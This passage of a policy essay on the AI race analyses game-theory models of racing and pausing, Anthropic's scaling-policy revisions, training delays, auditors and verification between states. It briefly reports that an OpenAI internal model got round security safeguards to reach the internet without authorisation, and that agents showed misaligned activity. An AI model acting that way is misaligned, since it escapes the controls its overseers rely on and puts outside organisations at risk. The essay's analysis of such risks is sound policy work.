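If A races while B pauses unconditionally, A expects to lose 4.95 from a catastrophe but gain 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 from its lead, for a net loss of 0.20. If A pauses while B races, A expects to lose 4.95 + 0.95 × 6 = 10.65.

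An unconditional pause therefore gives the rival a reason to race, since 0.20 is less than 0.95. A conditional pause removes that reason, because the rival would gain no lead by racing. Game theorists call a pair of choices an equilibrium if neither side would do better by changing only its own choice. Two conditional pauses are an equilibrium here, but so are two races. If both developers are already racing, each would be worse off if it paused alone.

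Advocates of racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out and rejects this view of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. It does so partly because racing makes an opponent more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states and allows the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence to exceed the benefit of winning, so the states can have a self-interested reason to pause.

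The argument that "it will happen anyway" also depends on how alike the models are. If each model has an independent 5% chance of being uncontrollable, two racing developers face a 9.75% chance that at least one is, and A's expected loss rises from 4.95 to about 9.7. A then does better to pause alone if a lead is worth less than about 4 units, because A's model would add to the risk that B's model already poses.

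### What the racing models find

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would sacrifice to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where teams do not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

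Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that lowers *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *se*. But it also adds ε of risk in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at full safety if this is above 1. The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 1.

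| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams, more enmity and, less obviously, more information all raise the risk in these cases. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour among the players of a simplified race.

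*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed, and the risk rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article by the authors' public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. In some markets with few firms, giving each one more resources can improve safety, so a compute cap could backfire.

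In the same model, competitors slow down if one firm credibly commits to a slower, safer course, because a slower competitor reduces the pressure to hurry when the winner is uncertain. In the two-developer table, by contrast, an unconditional pause encourages the rival to race, because whoever continues alone is sure to take the lead. A company considering a unilateral promise therefore needs to know whether its rivals are racing because they fear falling behind it or because they want to get ahead of it.

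Neither of these models lets firms watch one another and respond. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and try to explain the difficulty.

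In their model, two firms advance until they stop for good, and each advance risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither advances past the point where the hazard equals the proportional gain in its profits from advancing. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

If the news arrives late, racing until disaster can also be an equilibrium. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's profits rise with its own technology, *β* the rate at which they fall with its rival's, *λ* the hazard and *r* the discount rate. In a version with constant rates, perpetual racing stops being an equilibrium once news of a stop arrives at a rate above

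*rα*/(*λ* − *α* + *β*)

With *r* = 0.1, *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.25 and *λ* = 1, this is one fifteenth. If the rates are annual, firms can take up to 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped. That is a very loose requirement, but it assumes a hazard of 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster each year. If the hazard were below *α*, a firm would prefer to keep going whatever its rival did.

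The model also allows for distrust. Each firm may suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. With the same figures and only an 8% chance that the rival is rational, the effect of faster news is strange:

- If news takes more than about 2.3 years on average, the firms may manage to stop together, though they may also race.
- If it takes between about 7 months and 2.3 years, they always race to disaster. Waiting for proof that the rival has stopped is now cheap enough that neither will stop without it.
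- If it takes less than about 7 months, stopping first is worthwhile, because a rational rival will soon follow.

The dangerous middle range disappears when the chance of rationality is above roughly 12%. So when trust is very low, a little more transparency can do harm, but enough of it helps.

A later paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms change speed whenever they like while safety advances at a fixed fraction, *g*, of the maximum speed of development. Disaster becomes possible only when capability gets ahead of safety. At low risk racing is the equilibrium, and at high risk a simple strategy of pacing survives while all-out racing does not. In between, both are possible. For two tied firms, pacing along the safety limit is worth at least as much as racing if the effective hazard is at least

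(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

which is the extra growth in profits that racing brings. With the earlier values of *α* and *β*, and safety advancing at half the maximum speed, the hazard would have to be at least 12.5% a year. Firms in this model accept so much danger because they count only their own lost profits. Hidden internal models make pacing harder still, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

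*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates the gap between private and common interests in a model with three laboratories. With a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a racing laboratory would accept a month's delay only if the delay cut the hazard by 8.3% a month, 33 times the cut that would justify it under a common rule. With a 25% chance, the required cut is 1.7%, about seven times the cut needed under a common rule. Racing instead of coordinating adds 69 percentage points to the risk in the first case and 21 in the second. Both starting risks are assumptions, but the gap runs in the same direction in each case.

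### How much delay the United States can afford

Opponents of a US slowdown worry most about China. In the Forethought paper *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that they should focus on the US lead in compute rather than its lead in research. The United States is only a few months ahead in AI research but has about nine times as much AI compute. One leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because research does not divide neatly into parallel tasks.

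On that estimate, the US laboratory could slow to its counterpart's pace and keep its lead. Work that would have taken two years would take 3.8 years, leaving 1.8 extra years for safety. A complete halt would sacrifice much more of its lead, because a lead of a few months would be gone after a halt of the same length.

Compute also determines how many AI workers each country can run. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for everything else (8.5 units against 0.5, counting China's total as 1). If three US companies each ran a research programme of that size, the ratio would still be 15.

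Parrack adds that racing may be slower than it looks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. A slower pace would also give US companies time to secure their models. Without better security, China could close much of its gap with the US overnight by stealing weights or research secrets, or by training its own models on the outputs of American ones.

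The argument is weaker if China pools its compute and the United States cannot, or if export controls on chips fail. Parrack raises both objections and adds that the United States might lose its lead by accident. The ninefold advantage is also an average over a whole country, so the ratio of 3.5 could shrink quickly if the Chinese government gave most of its chips to one laboratory.

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. In his view, an immediate US pause would show China that the United States was serious about negotiating one. If China insisted on racing, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

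Amodei, who calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, appears to think that careful work and a moderate slowdown can make the risk very small. Parrack's figures support the extra year or two of delay that Amodei wants, but not the many years that Lifland thinks necessary. They also show a problem with Lifland's plan, because if the US lead is only a few months, a full pause would use it up in about that time, and negotiators would have only those months to work in.

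Amodei's case against a halt has a difficulty too. According to Mowshowitz, he answers the objection about China partly by pointing to other ways of restraining it, and he supports three bills on chips. The better those measures work, the longer the United States could stop without falling behind. Governments can therefore partly change how feasible a halt is, but Amodei's other objection, that a halt would delay great benefits, would remain.

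### Why a developer may abandon its rule

Suppose a developer adopts a sensible trigger for pausing, and a model meets it two years later. By then the company has paid for the training run. That money is gone whether or not the company uses the model, so it should not affect the decision, but the people who approved the spending will not want to admit they wasted it. The promise to pause has also become harder to keep, because it now means giving up a finished model instead of a hypothetical one.

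Investors have paid for growth, and they would bear the immediate cost of a pause while most of the benefit went to other people. In the running example, a company that counted only a tenth of the harm from an uncontrollable model would set *L* at 9.9, which would raise its break-even probability from 1% to 9.2%. At a *p* of 5%, continuing would serve the company's own interests even though the rule requires a pause.

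The company also chooses and runs most of the tests, so it can avoid a trigger without falsifying anything. It can test less thoroughly, wait for a longer study or conclude that an ambiguous result falls just short. If that fails, it can rewrite the rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit avoids the temptation to rewrite, but only because they assume a regulator that always acts in society's interest.

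A company that considers itself the most responsible can also argue against pausing on the grounds that it would hand the lead to someone worse. Amodei's version is a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic's safer practices attract staff and customers and push other companies to copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. But he concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that the strategy leads rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. Several companies can each sincerely believe they are the most responsible, and then none of them will pause.

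### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's promise to pause is the clearest test of such a promise so far. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that policy on 24 February.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the new version of the policy drops the commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections but moved strong defences against states stealing model weights to the recommendations. An update in April added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The company already had that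 freedom, and the statement sets no condition that would require a pause.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, but both those results and a long laboratory trial were inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had moved towards promoting AI rather than regulating it. Third, one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. The think tank RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

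These are good reasons to doubt the old policy, which was never as firm as it looked. A footnote allowed Anthropic to weaken its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protections. The first version of the policy made an exception only for an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because that would trigger expensive measures or a pause.

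The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic relaxed the rule just as a model was approaching the limit. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but that this was getting harder to rule out. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, at which AI doubles the pace of progress. It also turned the obligation into a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic did not avoid scrutiny, since it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

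Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider the revision a broken commitment. Williams and Freund were at first unhappy with the revision but came to prefer it to the alternatives, which were for Anthropic to pause and, in its own view, fall behind, or to use the exception and argue that its models added little risk. They thought it better to admit that the promise was unrealistic, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

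Both versions of Anthropic's policy make stronger protections depend on competitors. The old version began with strict requirements, which Anthropic could relax if rivals did not match them. The new one begins with weaker requirements, and Anthropic adopts stronger ones if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Two developers with the old kind of rule would both start out cautious, while two with the new kind could wait for each other indefinitely. Anthropic does promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better protections if the cost is comparable, but this applies only once a competitor has adopted them.

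Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the fifth version in less than five months. Rivals and investors can't plan around a promise that the company rewrites every few weeks, though frequent revision may be sensible when AI changes this fast.

### Two training delays

Lotz reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The delay came only weeks after the company ended its August pause.

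OpenAI's rule on security alerts during training covers events like a model reaching the internet without permission, so it could account for an initial halt. But the rule applies only to the activity that set off the alert and does not specify when to restart. Managers must have used their discretion to extend the delay to the company's most powerful models and set its length.

Anthropic's decision in November to delay pretraining its next model until at least January 2027 was discretionary. By Amodei's account, no incident prompted it, and no published trigger required it. By then, the company's policy only permitted a pause.

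This delay deserves some credit even though no rule required it. The company had dropped its promise to pause, but it postponed a major training run before anything went wrong. OpenAI acted after an incident, when continuing would have been embarrassing as well as dangerous. Both companies acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

Still, neither delay shows that a developer would keep a promise that required a large sacrifice. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Competitors also learn little from a discretionary delay about what the company will do next time. In the two-developer game, a pause restrains a rival only if the rival can predict it.

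### Outside evaluators, auditors and the law

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who can check a company's safety practices with roughly the same access as employees. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and the company has begun working with some. Such evaluators would reduce a developer's control over its own tests. They could also help people outside the company learn about an internal model sooner, which matters in Fudenberg and Koh's account of hidden capabilities.

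The findings of Armstrong and colleagues suggest that evaluators should limit what they tell rivals, who may take more risks if they learn exactly how close they are. Rivals can safely learn that a company has stopped or met its own conditions, so evaluators could confirm compliance to everyone and report capability details only to a regulator.

Evaluators who depend on the company's invitation can't force it to do anything. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the model is "highly capable" (a very high bar) and Anthropic has made significant redactions. Williams and Freund observe that the company otherwise sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand a review and approve the reviewers, which helps a little because the company doesn't have the only say over who examines it.

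Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to measure against.

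The Accord's main advantage is that it covers several rivals at once, which a single company's policy cannot do. But because the commitment is voluntary, each signatory is free to withdraw when it becomes burdensome. An auditor can expose a broken promise, and the embarrassment may deter small breaches, but it is unlikely to deter a company that believes its survival, or the lead in AI, is at stake.

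A binding law changes the incentives more directly, because a company that obeys it knows that domestic rivals must do the same. It also prevents the company from rewriting the rule itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show why firms might want such a law out of self-interest: common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Critics suspect that firms want regulation because it would protect established companies and their profits. Both motives could be present, so legislators should check whether a limit restrains the largest developers at least as much as newcomers. The bills in Congress would bind only companies within reach of US law.

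### Verification between states

A pause that includes China requires each country to be able to see what the other is doing. According to a report that Anthropic published in June, quoted in Goldstein (2026), *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a meaningful slowdown would require several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others had stopped. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, the chips have many legitimate uses, and whoever continues in secret could take the lead. Earlier arms-control systems took decades to build.

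The two-developer example suggests how reliable verification would need to be. Suppose two states have agreed to pause and one considers cheating. If the other catches it, both return to racing. If not, the cheater gains a lead worth *x* units. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of being missed is below about 4.2/*x*. Inspectors would need to catch only 16% of violations if the lead is worth 5 units, but 58% at 10 units and 92% at 50. This assumes that they catch the violation before the lead becomes decisive.

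Moderately good inspection might therefore be enough to sustain a pause between states that regard AI as one source of power among many. It would not be enough for a state that expected the first superintelligence to settle the contest for power, unless that state also believed it would probably lose control of the superintelligence. Evidence of this danger can partly substitute for inspection, because a state that takes the danger seriously has less to gain by cheating.

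The chip supply is the most promising thing to inspect. Training a frontier model takes many chips, and Goldstein notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their manufacture. Inspectors could track chips from the factory to the data centre and check how their owners use them. Goldstein doubts that China would agree, arguing that it is interested in safeguards largely as a way to reduce the US advantage.

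The White House has taken steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, a move Amodei welcomes. A hotline could help after an accident that one side is willing to report. But it would not reveal a training run that one side wanted to hide, so neither country could safely base a long pause on it.
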